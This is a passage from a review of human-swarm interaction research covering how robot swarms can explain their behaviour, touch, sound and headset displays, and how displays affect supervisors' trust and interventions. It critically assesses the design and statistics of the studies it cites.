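Naiseh and colleagues limited their study to swarms without explicit goals or group plans. Even so, 36 of the explanations and 22 of the questions concerned routes or schedules. One expert suggested that the swarm had stopped to recharge, as its original plan required. The experts were evidently thinking of planned fleets in some of their answers, so the survey is only partly about swarms in the strict sense.

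Experts also named three obstacles to explaining a swarm. Reading an explanation takes time and could distract a supervisor in an emergency. More robots produce more information, most of it irrelevant to the reader, and one expert expected the burden to be extreme with 100 robots. The data may be missing or out of date, so an explanation may not match what the swarm is doing now. One expert would hide outdated explanations, and another wanted software to measure how sound an explanation was before showing it.

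Filtering explanations could reduce the amount of information supervisors have to take in. Naiseh and colleagues describe an experiment by Mualla and colleagues in which people saw no explanations, explanations from every agent, or a filtered selection. People liked the filtered selection best, and it increased their trust and understanding.

### Would supervisors ask the same questions?

Naiseh and colleagues say their results reflect only the views of experts. Most of these experts study or build swarms, and they answered without a mission under way. An engineer can use the answer to "What is the response threshold function?" to change the program, but a supervisor with 200 drones in the air usually can't.

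Emergency crews may have other priorities. In earlier work at the University of Notre Dame, firefighters said that once a drone had found a victim, they wanted to give that victim all their attention. They might care less about how many drones agreed than about whether the person was really there. The survey is a useful list of things a swarm might have to explain, but its counts do not show which of them matter most to supervisors.

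### How much explanation people can take in

The same team tested explanations on people watching four simulated drones search for a person. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) calls the drones a swarm, but each one made its own decisions for a reason that the screen could show. For example, a drone might fly lower and slower because it had detected mist, or switch from searching to following because it had detected a person.

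In the first design, a large box showed the reason for each decision, the drone's response and the changes to its speed and height. Twenty-six students watched recordings of this display, and 83 per cent could not understand or check all the events that happened at the same time.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then put a short label beside each drone, giving only the event and the response. The large box now included frames from the drone's video, but it appeared only when the drone's confidence in its decision was low. An icon blinked if a drone needed a person to take over.

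They tested the new design with 78 people recruited online who had no experience operating drones, and with seven people experienced with drones. Each of the 78 saw one of five recordings, while the seven saw all five. Each recording lasted about 90 seconds and paused after an explanation appeared so that viewers could describe what was happening.

When two events happened at once, 64 per cent of the online participants who saw the short labels understood both, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw the detailed boxes. This is weak evidence that shorter explanations work better, because on average only about 16 people saw each recording, so the gap amounts to a few people, and the two groups watched different recordings. The groups' median workload scores were almost the same, at 86 with the labels and 84.5 with the boxes.

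People often missed false explanations. In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and started following it. Five of the seven experienced viewers believed a person was there. In another, a drone reported mist where there was none, and only two of the seven noticed the error. Because that drone was highly confident, the display left out the box with the video frames. A display that shows detail only when a robot is unsure gives the supervisor the least help when the robot is confident and wrong.

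Viewers could still check the drones' live video at the side of the screen. When a recording contained one event, more than 80 per cent of the online participants looked at the video or wanted to. When it contained two events, only about 20 per cent looked at the video from both drones.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept the drones' mistakes. But every viewer saw explanations, so the study cannot show that the explanations had this effect. People might have made the same errors if they had seen only the drones' movements.

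They recommend limiting an explanation to four pieces of information, roughly the number of details their participants reported correctly. They also recommend prioritizing decisions that could endanger the mission and making the evidence easy to check. These suggestions are sensible, but the study had at most two events at a time, and a swarm of 200 drones could produce dozens.

### Three answers to "why did the swarm split?"

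In that study, each explanation was about one drone's decision. When a swarm splits, no robot may have decided anything about the group.

Suppose robots A, B and C fly side by side at half a metre a second, 3 metres apart, with B in the middle. Each can hear any robot within 4 metres. Every two seconds, each robot averages its heading with the headings of the robots it can hear. A and B are flying straight ahead, but C has just turned 90 degrees away from them. Two seconds later, C is 4.1 metres from B and can hear neither A nor B, so it continues alone.

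There are at least three true answers to the question of why the swarm split:

- **The robot's rule:** Each robot averages its heading with those it can hear. C could hear nobody, so it kept its own heading.
- **The interactions:** The link between B and C broke before they had averaged their headings.
- **The whole group:** The swarm was too spread out to stay together when one robot turned sharply.

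The robots follow the same rule when the swarm stays together, so the rule alone does not explain why the swarm split this time. An engineer could use the answer about interactions to make the robots average more often. The answer about the group is the most useful to a supervisor, who could order the robots to close up before the next turn.

*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) includes a diagram called Coleman's boat, which shows how conditions in a group affect its members' actions and how those actions change the group. In this example, the group's wide spacing left B and C near the limit of their range. C's turn then broke their link, which split the group. A full explanation needs all these steps, but they are much harder to find among 200 drones, where many links may break without causing a split.

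### Testing an explanation by rerunning the simulation

A computer can test an explanation by repeating the simulation with one factor changed. If the swarm still splits, that factor was not necessary for the split:

| What changes | Distance from B to C after two seconds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.1 metres | C leaves the others |
| A is absent | 4.1 metres | C still leaves B |
| C flies straight ahead | 3.0 metres | The swarm stays together |
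| The robots start 2 metres apart | 3.2 metres | The swarm stays together |
| The robots average every second | 3.6 metres | The swarm stays together |

C gets just as far from B when A is absent, so A did not pull B away from C, even though B includes A's heading in its average. Changing C's turn, the spacing or the time between averages would have prevented the split. The display should probably emphasise the factor that the supervisor can control.

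Changing one factor at a time can also miss a cause. If A had turned 90 degrees the other way at the same moment as C, the swarm would have lost both robots. Correcting either turn alone would still leave the other robot flying off, so each turn would look unimportant, and the computer would have to correct both.

Where chance affects the swarm, the computer has to run each version many times and compare how often the swarm splits. It also needs an accurate simulation. *Enabling trustworthiness in human-swarm systems through a digital twin* (Soorati, Naiseh and colleagues) describes a simulation platform for human-swarm teams that might serve this purpose.

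In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of test for up to five simulated vehicles. When a user asks, for example, why a car changed lanes, a language model can rerun the simulation up to ten times with a vehicle added, removed or made to act differently, and it uses the results to write an explanation. In one case, a car had changed lanes because another was merging into its path. When the simulator stopped the other car from merging, the first car stayed in its lane.

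The researchers tried five language models with and without the simulator, and had a different language model score the explanations against an expert's. Average correctness was higher with the simulator for all five, ranging from 3.2 to 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.6 to 3.7 without it. This comparison favours the simulator because the researchers used the best-scoring explanation from several rounds with it, but allowed only one attempt without it.

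They did not use prediction scores to pick the explanations, so those scores are a fairer test. The scoring model had to choose a vehicle's goal from four options:

| What the scoring model received | Correct goals |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 56% |
| Explanations written without the simulator | 45 to 59%, depending on the language model |
| Explanations written with the simulator | 50 to 73%, depending on the language model |

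Without the simulator, explanations from four of the five language models made the scoring model worse at this task than it was with no explanation. With the simulator, explanations from three of those four models helped, while the fourth model's did not improve. Most of these scores have margins of error of about 10 percentage points, so the differences are uncertain. When the task was to predict a vehicle's next action, the simulator improved the results for two models and worsened them for three.

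Gyevnár and colleagues did not have people judge the explanations, and they say it is unclear how the method would work with many more agents. Each vehicle in their simulations had its own goal, so "why" questions were easier to answer than they would be for a swarm that had split.

### Controllers that people can read

Designers can make part of the explanation easier by giving robots programs that people can read. A behaviour tree, for example, arranges conditions and actions in branches that the robot checks in a set order. A simple tree for the flood search might be:

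1. If the battery is low, return to the truck.
2. Otherwise, if another drone is too close, move away.
3. Otherwise, if the drone has found a good roof, return and recruit others.
4. Otherwise, keep searching.

A designer can write the tree by hand or have a computer evolve it. The computer tries many trees in simulation, keeps those that produce the best swarms, and combines or alters them to make new ones. An evolved tree can be large and contain branches that do nothing, but a person can usually simplify it. An evolved neural network is much harder to read because its behaviour depends on many numerical connections.

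A readable tree explains what one robot is doing but, like the averaging rule, does not predict what the group will do. A display can come closer to explaining the group by counting the drones on each branch. If the swarm stops and the display shows 150 of its 200 drones moving away from a neighbour, the supervisor has good reason to suspect overcrowding rather than low batteries, and could order the drones to spread out.

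*CommandSwarm* (2026) uses language models to turn spoken or written requests into behaviour trees, and a parser checks each tree before the robots use it. A parser can catch a badly formed tree, but a well-formed tree can still make a swarm behave in a way nobody wanted.

### What language models can explain

Most recent systems that combine language models with swarms are for giving commands. *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) uses language models to interpret what a user wants and adapt the command to the robots' current state. *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026) lets untrained people describe and demonstrate gestures, then generates code that makes the robots respond to them. Users controlled 50 simulated robots with these gestures. Neither system is mainly meant to explain why a swarm did something.

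Explaining is easier when the robots follow a plan. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* describes a mission-planning system in which designers write the mission's rules in temporal logic, a notation for the order in which things must happen. One rule might be to rescue casualties before fighting major fires. A language model proposes subtasks that obey these rules, and a person confirms or corrects them.

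In one simulated gas fire, the plan was to use a metal mesh, with water and soil as alternatives. A drone searched for two minutes without finding a mesh, so the system switched to water. The computer has a record of the original choice and the reason for the change, so a screen could accurately display, "No mesh found after two minutes. Using water."

Human checking raised the average quality score of these plans, based on comparison with experts' plans, from 5.9 to 9.8. It also raised the average number of tasks the robots finished from 57.4 to 97.6. In a user study, 18 volunteers, only three of whom had relevant expertise, made better plans with the system than by hand, scoring 9.0 against 7.9.

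Checking can be demanding, though. In an 11-minute simulation with 40 robots, the supervisor used the interface 140 times, about once every five seconds. The scores measure the quality of the plans, not whether people understood the reasons for them or could spot a false reason.

Emergent behaviour has no such plan. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) distinguishes it from collective behaviour, a broader term that also covers groups under central control. A language model can summarise a plan from its text, but it needs a record of the robots' interactions and a way to test which ones mattered to explain emergent behaviour.

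*LLM2Swarm* (2024) includes an early attempt to describe a swarm that has no central plan. When a user asks for information, a selected robot briefly summarizes the robots' interactions. In a demonstration, the researchers judged the summary correct and understandable, but they did not measure accuracy over repeated trials. Even an accurate summary may not identify a cause. The robot might report that B lost contact with C, but not whether closer spacing would have kept them in contact.

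A language model might also give a convincing but wrong cause. Given the positions and headings of A, B and C, it could easily write that A had pulled B away when it had not. The display should therefore separate what the robots reported from what the model inferred, and show whether a rerun supported the inference.

### Do explanations change how people rely on a swarm?

None of the recent experiments on swarm supervision by researchers at Southampton and Bournemouth seems to answer this question directly. Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues varied the quality of the data in *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2023), and Hunt and colleagues varied the number of drones.

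In their 2025 study of drone deliveries, Abioye and colleagues suggested that the display could show how certain a forecast was and recommend fewer drones when there were more than necessary, but they tested neither idea. They also asked participants about trust, but did not analyse the answers because the questionnaire failed a reliability check.

*Do Language Models Help or Harm?* (Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues, 2026) examined how explanations written by language models affected people's understanding, confidence and accuracy. But its participants were identifying dog breeds in pictures, a task with no moving robots and no interactions to work out.

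*Explainable Alerts for Drone Swarm-based Search and Rescue* (Andersen and Michaelsen, 2023), a master's thesis from Aalborg, comes closer to swarm supervision. It examines how much detail alerts should contain. People under high mental load responded significantly faster, and not necessarily less accurately. The thesis also discusses the risk that people will lose expertise by trusting the AI too much.

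A University of Southampton project would adapt explanations to the supervisor's trust. Researchers plan to estimate trust by monitoring brain signals that occur when people notice undesirable behaviour. The swarm would get more autonomy when trust was high, and the supervisor could take manual control when trust was low. Such a system would need to check whether the trust was justified. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study, five of the seven experienced viewers accepted a drone's mistaken identification of an object as a person while the drone was following it, and giving that drone more autonomy would have made the mistake worse.

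## What can touch, sound and immersive displays convey?

Supervisors have to look at maps, charts and written explanations to use them, but they may already be looking at something else. During the flood search, the supervisor might also have to watch live video of a roof and read messages from the helicopter crew. *Haptic Shape-Based Management of Robot Teams in Cordon and Patrol* (McDonald, Colton and colleagues, 2017) explains that two tasks can interfere with each other when they depend on the same sense. The supervisor might notice a signal they can feel or hear without looking away from other work.

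Researchers describe both such signals and new ways of giving commands as multimodal, so the two are easily confused. In *Extreme Scalability*, Haas, Fields and colleagues (2010) asked 12 Marines to place waypoints, targets and areas of interest on a map by speaking a word and touching the screen. Seven almost always spoke first. This finding is useful for designing commands, but the swarm's location was shown only visually, as a red circle on the map.

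A device that pushes back against the hand can take a person's commands and give them information about the swarm at the same time. Experiments with these devices therefore need to test whether people understood the swarm better or just found it easier to control.

### Turning a group measure into force or vibration

A touch, or haptic, display turns one of the group measures used in a summary display into the strength, direction or rhythm of something the supervisor can feel.

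Connectedness would suit vibration. Let d be the shortest radio range that would still keep all 200 drones in one linked group. If their real range is 100 metres, a belt could begin to vibrate when d reaches 80 and vibrate at full strength at 100:

strength = (d − 80) ÷ (100 − 80)

At 90 metres, the belt would vibrate at half strength. The supervisor would feel this warning before the swarm split, whereas a count of linked groups changes only after it splits. The same formula would work for the swarm's spread, but dispersal and a split would feel alike. They can also look alike on a summary display.

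Force is better for showing how much of a command the swarm has still to carry out. Suppose the supervisor turns a handle to order a 60-degree turn, and the handle pushes back with 0.05 newtons for each degree that remains. The force starts at 3 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-gram object. If the flock turns at 3 degrees a second, as one did in Brown and colleagues' trials, the force would fall to zero in 20 seconds. The fading push might discourage the supervisor from sending another command too early.

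A slow link would spoil this effect. With a delay of 10 seconds each way, the handle would push back at full strength for the first 20 seconds and would keep pushing for 10 seconds after the flock had finished turning. Delayed forces can also make a person overcorrect, so that the hand and the handle push each other back and forth. Vibration avoids this back-and-forth because it does not move the hand.

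Opposite forces can also cancel out, as opposite headings do in an average. If a computer adds up the pushes that obstacles exert on every robot, the supervisor may feel no force when the swarm is squeezed between two walls. A designer could instead add up only the strengths of the pushes, ignoring their directions, and show the total as vibration. The supervisor would then know that the swarm was squeezed, but not which way to steer it.

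### Feeling the shape of a team

McDonald and colleagues at Brigham Young University built a more elaborate touch display for ten simulated robots that surround buildings and travel between them. The person moved a cursor on the screen with a desktop device whose grip could push back against the hand.

When the robots surrounded a building, the computer placed a chain of overlapping virtual balls along their ring. The deeper the person pressed the cursor into the chain, the stronger the force they felt, so they could feel where the ring was. Another force acted like a floor and kept the cursor level with the robots.

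The person could use the device in three ways:

- **Exploring the shape:** The balls stayed still, so the person could feel the ring without changing it.
- **Changing the shape:** The balls moved when the person pushed hard enough, and the robots moved with them. Simulated friction made the ring hold its new shape like modelling clay.
- **Changing the spacing:** Moving the cursor away from the team's centre drew robots toward that side. A virtual spring pulled the hand back toward the centre, and its strength showed how far the cursor had moved. At the strongest setting, the smallest gap between robots was a quarter of the normal size and the largest was one and three-quarters.

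Only the first is purely a display, because in the other two the force also helps the person give a command. The clay's resistance came from the simulated material, so a stiff patch did not mean that the robots there were having trouble moving.

### The reconnaissance experiment

Nineteen people aged 21 to 30 used this system to search for hidden points around buildings. The points came in groups of one, two or three, and a group counted only if the robots detected all of its points within a short time, so people had to mould the team into a suitable shape. The sensors were also unreliable. A robot detected a point 80 per cent of the time when directly over it and about 50 per cent of the time at the edge of its range, and 10 per cent of readings with no point in range were false alarms.

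The researchers deliberately made people divide their attention. One screen showed the robots and another showed their sensor readings. People also received messages with orders to move, suggestions about where to search, and questions that tested their situation awareness.

After about half an hour of training, each person completed four six-minute sessions: easy and hard versions of the task, each with and without force feedback. The hard versions had more points to find.

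| Measure | Effect of force feedback |
|---|---|
| Points found, easy setting | About 5 percentage points more, not significant |
| Points found, hard setting | Significantly more |
| Situation awareness | About 2.5 points higher, not significant |
| Workload, hard setting | About 5 points higher, not significant |
| Speed and accuracy of replies to messages | No significant difference |

Force feedback therefore helped when the work was harder, but the reason is uncertain. McDonald and colleagues suggest that people could feel the ring while looking at the sensor readings on the other screen, which would be a benefit of sensing. They also suggest that people may have used the force to get the cursor into position faster, which would be a benefit of control. Recording where people looked could help to tell these explanations apart.

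The results fit the second explanation at least as well as the first. Force feedback helped most when people were changing the team's shape by hand, and it made no significant difference when they were changing the spacing or travelling. Situation awareness did not clearly improve, although 19 people are too few to rule out a modest gain in awareness or a modest rise in workload. Some earlier studies of people flying single drones found that force feedback raised workload.

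Another seven people tried the task with force feedback on throughout and the sensor readings on the same screen as the robots. When the robots' positions disappeared from the screen, average scores fell by at most 2 per cent in the easy setting and 6 per cent in the hard one, and workload rose by 1.7 and 5 per cent respectively.

This small trial is promising, but it had no condition in which people could neither see the robots nor feel the force feedback. People might have done fairly well without the force, because they knew that the robots would form a ring around the buildings, which they could still see. The sensor readings probably also revealed roughly where some robots were.

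### Feeling obstacles near the swarm

Earlier experiments gave force feedback to people steering swarms around obstacles. In *Using Haptic Feedback in Human Robotic Swarms Interaction* (2013), Nunnally, Walker and colleagues found that it improved performance in some environments but not in others. Their companion paper, *Using Coverage for Measuring the Effect of Haptic Feedback* (2013), measured how much ground the swarm covered. Force feedback significantly increased coverage in all but one environment, where the difference was not significant.

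Nunnally and colleagues concluded that force feedback did no harm in any environment they tested. A small loss is still possible, so the gains they found are more informative. The experiment at Brigham Young also found that force feedback helped. Because it used a different task and a smaller team, it supports the general idea but does not replicate the earlier work.

Supervisors probably still need a screen even when they have touch feedback. *Using Haptic Feedback in Human-Swarm Interaction* reports two studies of forces that signaled nearby obstacles. The forces could improve performance, but people did best when they could both feel and see them. A supervisor who feels a push to the left knows at once that something is in the way on the right, and can then look at the map to see what it is.

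### Sound and combined warnings

Sound and vibration can reach a supervisor who is not looking at the display or holding a device. Haas's *Integrating Auditory Warnings with Tactile Cues in Multimodal Displays for Challenging Environments* identifies two important needs for soldiers who control robots: tracking where things are and receiving warnings of hazards. A vibrating belt could meet both needs, since a vibration on the left hip can signal trouble to the left.

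The US Army Research Laboratory tested combined visual, sound and touch cues with a simulated swarm that accompanied a convoy and searched for roadside bombs. The swarm monitored its own condition, and a display used the cues to signal changes. The test took place in the first year of a project that later had Marines give commands by voice and touch. *Effective robot team control methodologies for battlefield applications* (Fields, Haas and colleagues, 2009) describes the method.

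People monitored the swarm and responded to the signals while also doing a robot-planning task. Roundtree and colleagues report that these people detected and recognised the signals with 99.9 per cent accuracy. This is strong evidence that people can notice and identify a warning about a swarm while doing something else.

Near-perfect accuracy in recognising signals is not evidence that people understood the swarm. Someone can recognise the signal for "gap in the formation" every time without knowing how large the gap is, why it opened or whether it will close by itself. The accuracy figure also doesn't measure whether people chose the right response. With accuracy this high, one kind of cue can hardly score higher than another, so response times would be a better guide to which sense works best.

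A warning can also be no better than the measure that triggers it. In the second year of the project, the robots formed a ring around the convoy, and the swarm had two ways of checking that the convoy was covered. One looked for the largest gap between neighbouring robots. The other, which needed less computing, drew a box around the convoy and another around the swarm, and counted the convoy as covered if its box was inside the swarm's. Two robots at opposite corners could pass the second check while most of the ring was empty, so a supervisor who relied on a warning sound would hear nothing.

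False alarms cause the opposite problem. If only two of 12 alarms are real, as in the earlier example of the faulty drones, a supervisor who recognizes every alarm perfectly is still interrupted ten times needlessly, and a sound is harder to ignore than a dot on a map.

Designers can also turn data into continuous sound, a technique called sonification. For a swarm, the computer could play one steady note for each linked group, so that a split would turn a single note into a chord. The pitch could rise as the swarm spreads out. The supervisor might notice a change without checking a screen, but might also stop hearing a note that had not changed for ten minutes, and radio conversation could mask the sound. An experiment should therefore test whether people can name the sounds after training and whether they still notice changes late in a long shift.

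### Seeing the swarm in a headset

Virtual reality surrounds the viewer with a simulated scene, while augmented reality adds graphics to a view of the real world. Both might help when drones fly at different heights. Two drones that overlap on a flat map may be 40 metres apart vertically, and a headset can make that gap visible. A flat map could also show the gap by labelling each drone with its height, so a useful test would compare how well people judge the swarm in a headset and on a good flat display.

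Two studies from November 2026 put people in virtual reality but did not make that comparison. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, 24 people used a simulated sheepdog to herd 25 moving agents into a pen. They either drove the dog with a joystick or gave it orders such as circling left or driving the flock forward. They penned an average of 20 agents with the orders and 10 with the joystick, and reported a lower workload with the orders (9.66 versus 11.87 on a 21-point scale).

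Everyone wore a headset under both conditions, so the gain came from the method of control. The dog calculated the flock's outline and where to stand, which people using the joystick had to judge for themselves. In effect, the computer used a summary of the swarm to carry out the order, so the person didn't have to read one.

A stray agent could shift the flock's calculated centre in that summary, much as one can shift Walker's cross, so the researchers made the computer ignore groups of fewer than three. This helps the dog herd the main flock. Designers of visual displays should consider the same correction, but they should show the strays separately, because it would otherwise hide them from the supervisor.

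Participants in the study scored the same on a virtual reality sickness questionnaire before and after the experiment. This offers some reassurance about comfort, but the trials lasted only nine minutes in total, and a supervisor might have to wear a headset for hours.

*Fluidic Body* is also mainly about control. A camera tracks the user's hand, and the swarm behaves like a fluid that fills the hand's outline. Opening the hand makes the swarm soft enough to flow around obstacles, closing it packs the robots together so they can push things, and raising it spreads them out.

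In virtual reality, 17 people had to push an object aside with 16 robots and then lead all the robots through the gap. All 17 succeeded with the fluid method. Eight succeeded with an existing method that assigned a robot to each joint of the hand and could not switch the swarm between soft and hard. Workload averaged 30 with the fluid method and 63 with the existing one. The researchers acknowledge that some of the advantage may come from being able to adjust the swarm at all, rather than from controlling it as a fluid.

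The robots turned blue when the user chose the soft setting and red when the user chose the hard one, so the colour was closer to a display of the last command than to a measure of how tightly the robots had packed together. The experiment did not test the colours separately. Users could also tell which setting they were asking for without looking, by feeling whether their own hand was open or closed.

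When 88 people tried the system with physical robots at a public demonstration, some had trouble sensing where their hand was in relation to the camera unless they looked at a display. A vibration when the hand reached the edge of the camera's view might help. On average, participants rated the feeling that their hand directly controlled the swarm 3.81 out of 5. The demonstration did not compare the system with another method, and the visitors had chosen to try it.

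Augmented reality is most useful to someone who can see the real robots. Libby and colleagues' headset display placed fault information over each robot. Another student project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, *swARm* by James, Mara and Stelea (2021), lets several people control a swarm through headsets. These projects show that the technology works, but testing whether it helps people understand a swarm would require an experiment comparing headsets with a tablet or monitor.

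A supervisor several kilometres away can't see the robots, so there is nothing in view to label, and a virtual scene would be needed instead. That scene would have the same delays and missing data as a map. A headset that blocks out the room would also make it harder to watch other screens or talk to colleagues, which defeats the purpose of freeing the supervisor's eyes. Viewpoint also matters, since people in Capelli and colleagues' virtual room had trouble recognising formations when looking across the floor.

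### Matching the message to the sense

Touch and sound are best for a few simple, urgent messages. The screen is still better for anything the supervisor has to compare or look up, such as how many drones back each of five roofs.

| Message | Suitable display | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Something needs attention | Vibration or sound, with details on a screen | People recognised signals almost perfectly in the convoy study |
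| Where the team's edge is while the supervisor reshapes it | Force | One experiment with 19 people and ten robots |
| An obstacle is close while the supervisor steers | Force and a screen together | Several experiments, with gains in some environments |
| The swarm is about to split | Vibration | A proposal that needs testing |
| The swarm is still carrying out a command | Force on a fast link, a screen on a slow one | A proposal that needs testing |
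| Drones are at different heights | Possibly virtual reality | The 2026 studies did not compare it with a flat screen |
| Which nearby robot has a fault | Augmented reality | Demonstrations |

Supervisors can feel force feedback only while they are holding the device. Urgent warnings should therefore go to a belt, wristband or speaker, which can still reach a supervisor who has let go of the controls, for example to answer the radio.

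## Do supervisors who see more intervene better?

A warning on a belt or a screen is useful only if it helps the supervisor make a better decision. Experiments on swarm displays often measure something else, such as how well people understand the swarm, how much they trust it or how hard they have to work. These outcomes don't always improve together. Someone may understand a swarm well but be too busy to correct it, or trust it more without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

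Even the final score can hide how well a person intervened. Suppose the 200 drones in the flood search, left alone, would choose the right roof in 80 searches out of 100. Here are two invented supervisors:

| | Busy supervisor | Sparing supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices corrected, out of 20 | 18 | 7 |
| Right choices spoiled, out of 80 | 11 | 0 |
| Right choices at the end | 87 | 87 |

The supervisor who intervenes often needs a display that makes it clearer when the swarm is right, while the one who rarely intervenes needs more warning of its mistakes. A researcher who recorded only the figure of 87 would not know which display to build.

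### Adding links and a graph

In 2017, Walker tested whether extra information would improve people's performance and trust. Twenty-two people steered a flock of 32 simulated robots past obstacles to look for 100 hidden targets. A single robot had to watch a target for 20 seconds to identify it, but five robots together needed four seconds, so people had a reason to keep the swarm together. They could give the flock a heading or call the robots to their common centre.

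One group saw the robots, the area and the number of targets found. The other group also saw a line between any two robots that could communicate and, beside the map, a graph of the swarm's size and the targets it found over the past minute. Everyone did three five-minute trials. In the second and third, the robots' tendency to line up with their neighbours weakened five times, simulating a fault.

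| Measure | Group with extra information |
|---|---|
| Targets identified | No significant difference (p = .104) |
| Targets identified or partly examined | More, but just short of significance (p = .062) |
| Trust reported during the trials | No significant difference (p = .123) |
| Trust reported after each trial | Lower (p = .004) |
| Workload | Higher (p < .001) |

The group with more information did slightly better, if anything, so these results don't support Walker's claim in the dissertation's conclusion that the additions led to poorer performance. The differences in trust and workload are also less certain than they look, because the tests seem to treat several trials by the same person as independent.

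Many participants called the extra information unnecessary or distracting. Walker suspects that the graph drew their eyes away from the swarm, and recommends drawing such information on the swarm itself, for example as a cone that widens when the robots' headings spread out. This is plausible, but the group received the links and the graph together, so either could have caused the trouble.

The imitation faults did not significantly affect trust or the number of finds. They may have been too mild to matter, or people may have missed them. The experiment therefore does not show whether the extra information would help a supervisor deal with a serious fault.

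### What people base their trust on

People in the same experiment trusted the swarm less when its robots pointed in more varied directions. This variation in direction accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in trust during the trials, while the number of targets found accounted for less than 5 per cent. Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020) also found in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* that people tend to judge a swarm by its physical characteristics because they cannot clearly see how well it is doing its task.

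Judging a swarm by its appearance could lead a supervisor to intervene at the wrong time. *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots* (Nam, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared manual steering, full autonomy and a mixture of the two. People changed the degree of autonomy when their trust was low. A supervisor who trusts tidy swarms might therefore take over from an untidy one that only needs time to settle, or fail to intervene when a tidy one is flying to the wrong district.

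People can also trust a swarm because it is reliable, or because it shows them enough to check it. Abioye and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which 32 people worked with swarms that differed in reliability and transparency. Trust from either source was associated with more reliance on the swarm and faster responses. But people whose trust rested on reliability correctly rejected fewer of the swarm's mistakes, while those whose trust rested on transparency rejected more.

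This is the best evidence here that seeing more can improve a supervisor's decisions, although it is a correlation from one small experiment. The result makes sense, because a supervisor who knows only that the drones have been right about 19 roofs in a row will probably accept their judgment of the twentieth. A supervisor who can also see that a single faulty camera produced most of the support for that judgment has a reason to reject it. The researchers concluded that people who share decisions with a swarm need transparency especially when the swarm is highly reliable.

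Raising trust may not change how much people rely on a swarm. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) point out in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* that experiments have produced conflicting results on whether trust connects a machine's reliability to people's reliance on it. Researchers studying reliance should therefore record what people accept and reject, and treat trust questionnaire scores as a separate result.

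### Better pictures and slower decisions

More information can help a person make better decisions but leave time for fewer of them. In a 2023 experiment, Abioye and colleagues asked 120 people to send simulated drones over a park in Southampton and judge whether each picture the drones returned showed a casualty. One group had only low-resolution pictures. The other could also request a sharper picture, but had to wait for a drone to fly out from its base, take it and return.

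| | Low-resolution pictures only | Sharper pictures on request |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures judged | 720 | 656 |
| Judged correctly | 524 (73%) | 570 (87%) |
| Real casualties dismissed | 83 | 49 |

The number of casualties that people identified did not differ significantly between the groups. People who could request sharper pictures dismissed far fewer real casualties, but they also judged fewer pictures, and any casualties in the pictures they didn't judge went unidentified too. Abioye and colleagues conclude that data quality had almost no effect on success, which understates the benefit of the sharper pictures.

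People with the sharper pictures reported more trust, a higher workload and better performance. Abioye and colleagues say the two groups actually performed about equally well, but their combined score gives speed twice the weight of accuracy. Reversing the weights would have favored the group with sharper pictures. The right weights depend on the mission. A rescue service with one helicopter can't respond to many false alarms, while one with plenty of crews may prefer to search quickly and check doubtful cases on the ground.

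Participants judged pictures and could assign each drone to an area themselves. The experiment therefore shows how better evidence affects a single judgement. It is much less informative about when to interfere with behaviour that emerges from the drones' interactions.

### Doing worse than an idle supervisor

People can have plenty of information and still make a swarm perform worse. In a 2013 experiment by Kolling and colleagues, 32 people guided simulated robots that collected information from objects appearing at random on a map. An object lost value while no robot was close enough to collect from it. The screen showed every robot in contact with the base, the links between robots, and the value of each object the robots had detected.

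Each person had a 25-minute training session, followed by seven five-minute missions. Kolling and colleagues compared selecting robots with using beacons, and also ran swarms with no supervisor. In the simplest of these, each robot moved in a straight line until something stopped it, then set off in a random direction. The supervised robots also began every mission this way, so this swarm shows what would have happened if the supervisor had done nothing.

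The table gives the share of the available information that swarms of 100 robots collected:

| Map | Nobody intervenes | People select robots | People place beacons | Best automatic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 64% | 49% | 38% | 75% |
| Two rooms | 44% | 38% | 33% | 53% |
| Scattered obstacles | 34% | 36% | 31% | 60% |
| Corridors and rooms | 29% | 35% | 30% | 42% |
| Mixed obstacles, no map in advance | 35% | 37% | 34% | 61% |

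People did significantly worse than an idle supervisor on the open map, but the difference was not significant on the last three maps. Kolling and colleagues stress that people adapted well to obstacles, because their results fell less than those of the simple automatic swarms. This is true, but people's results also had less room to fall because they were so poor on the open map.

People who selected robots narrowly beat one simple program, in which robots moved at random and stopped at any object they sensed. On the four maps with obstacles, people scored 719 on average and the program scored 695. But this lead disappears when the scores are adjusted for how much information was available. Two other programs, in which robots moved toward objects and kept away from walls and one another, beat people on every map.

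The comparison is somewhat unfair to people. Kolling and colleagues wrote the programs for this exact task, while people could give only general commands, such as gathering or spreading out. They point out that real missions can change in ways no programmer expected, which is a good reason to have a supervisor. The task never changed in any of the missions, so they didn't test this.

Practice may matter more than the display. One person who had helped design the system, and who selected robots, collected 72 per cent of the information on the open map using the same screen as the novices. This was a single mission, but the result was higher than the idle supervisor's.

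Among people who commanded robots by selecting them, those who gave more commands tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.41, just short of significance). The correlation was strongest with 200 robots, at 0.79. Each selection command affected about 10 robots, compared with about 30 for a command given through a beacon, and people whose beacon commands affected more robots tended to score lower (−0.45). This pattern suggests that broad commands caused much of the harm, although skilled people may simply have given more commands and targeted them more precisely.

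### Limiting the supervisor's influence

A swarm of 200 drones can survive the loss of any one, but a single bad order to all of them could ruin a search. Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, warn that a supervisor with too much control becomes a single point of failure. They want the robots to treat a command as extra information and weigh it alongside what they have found themselves.

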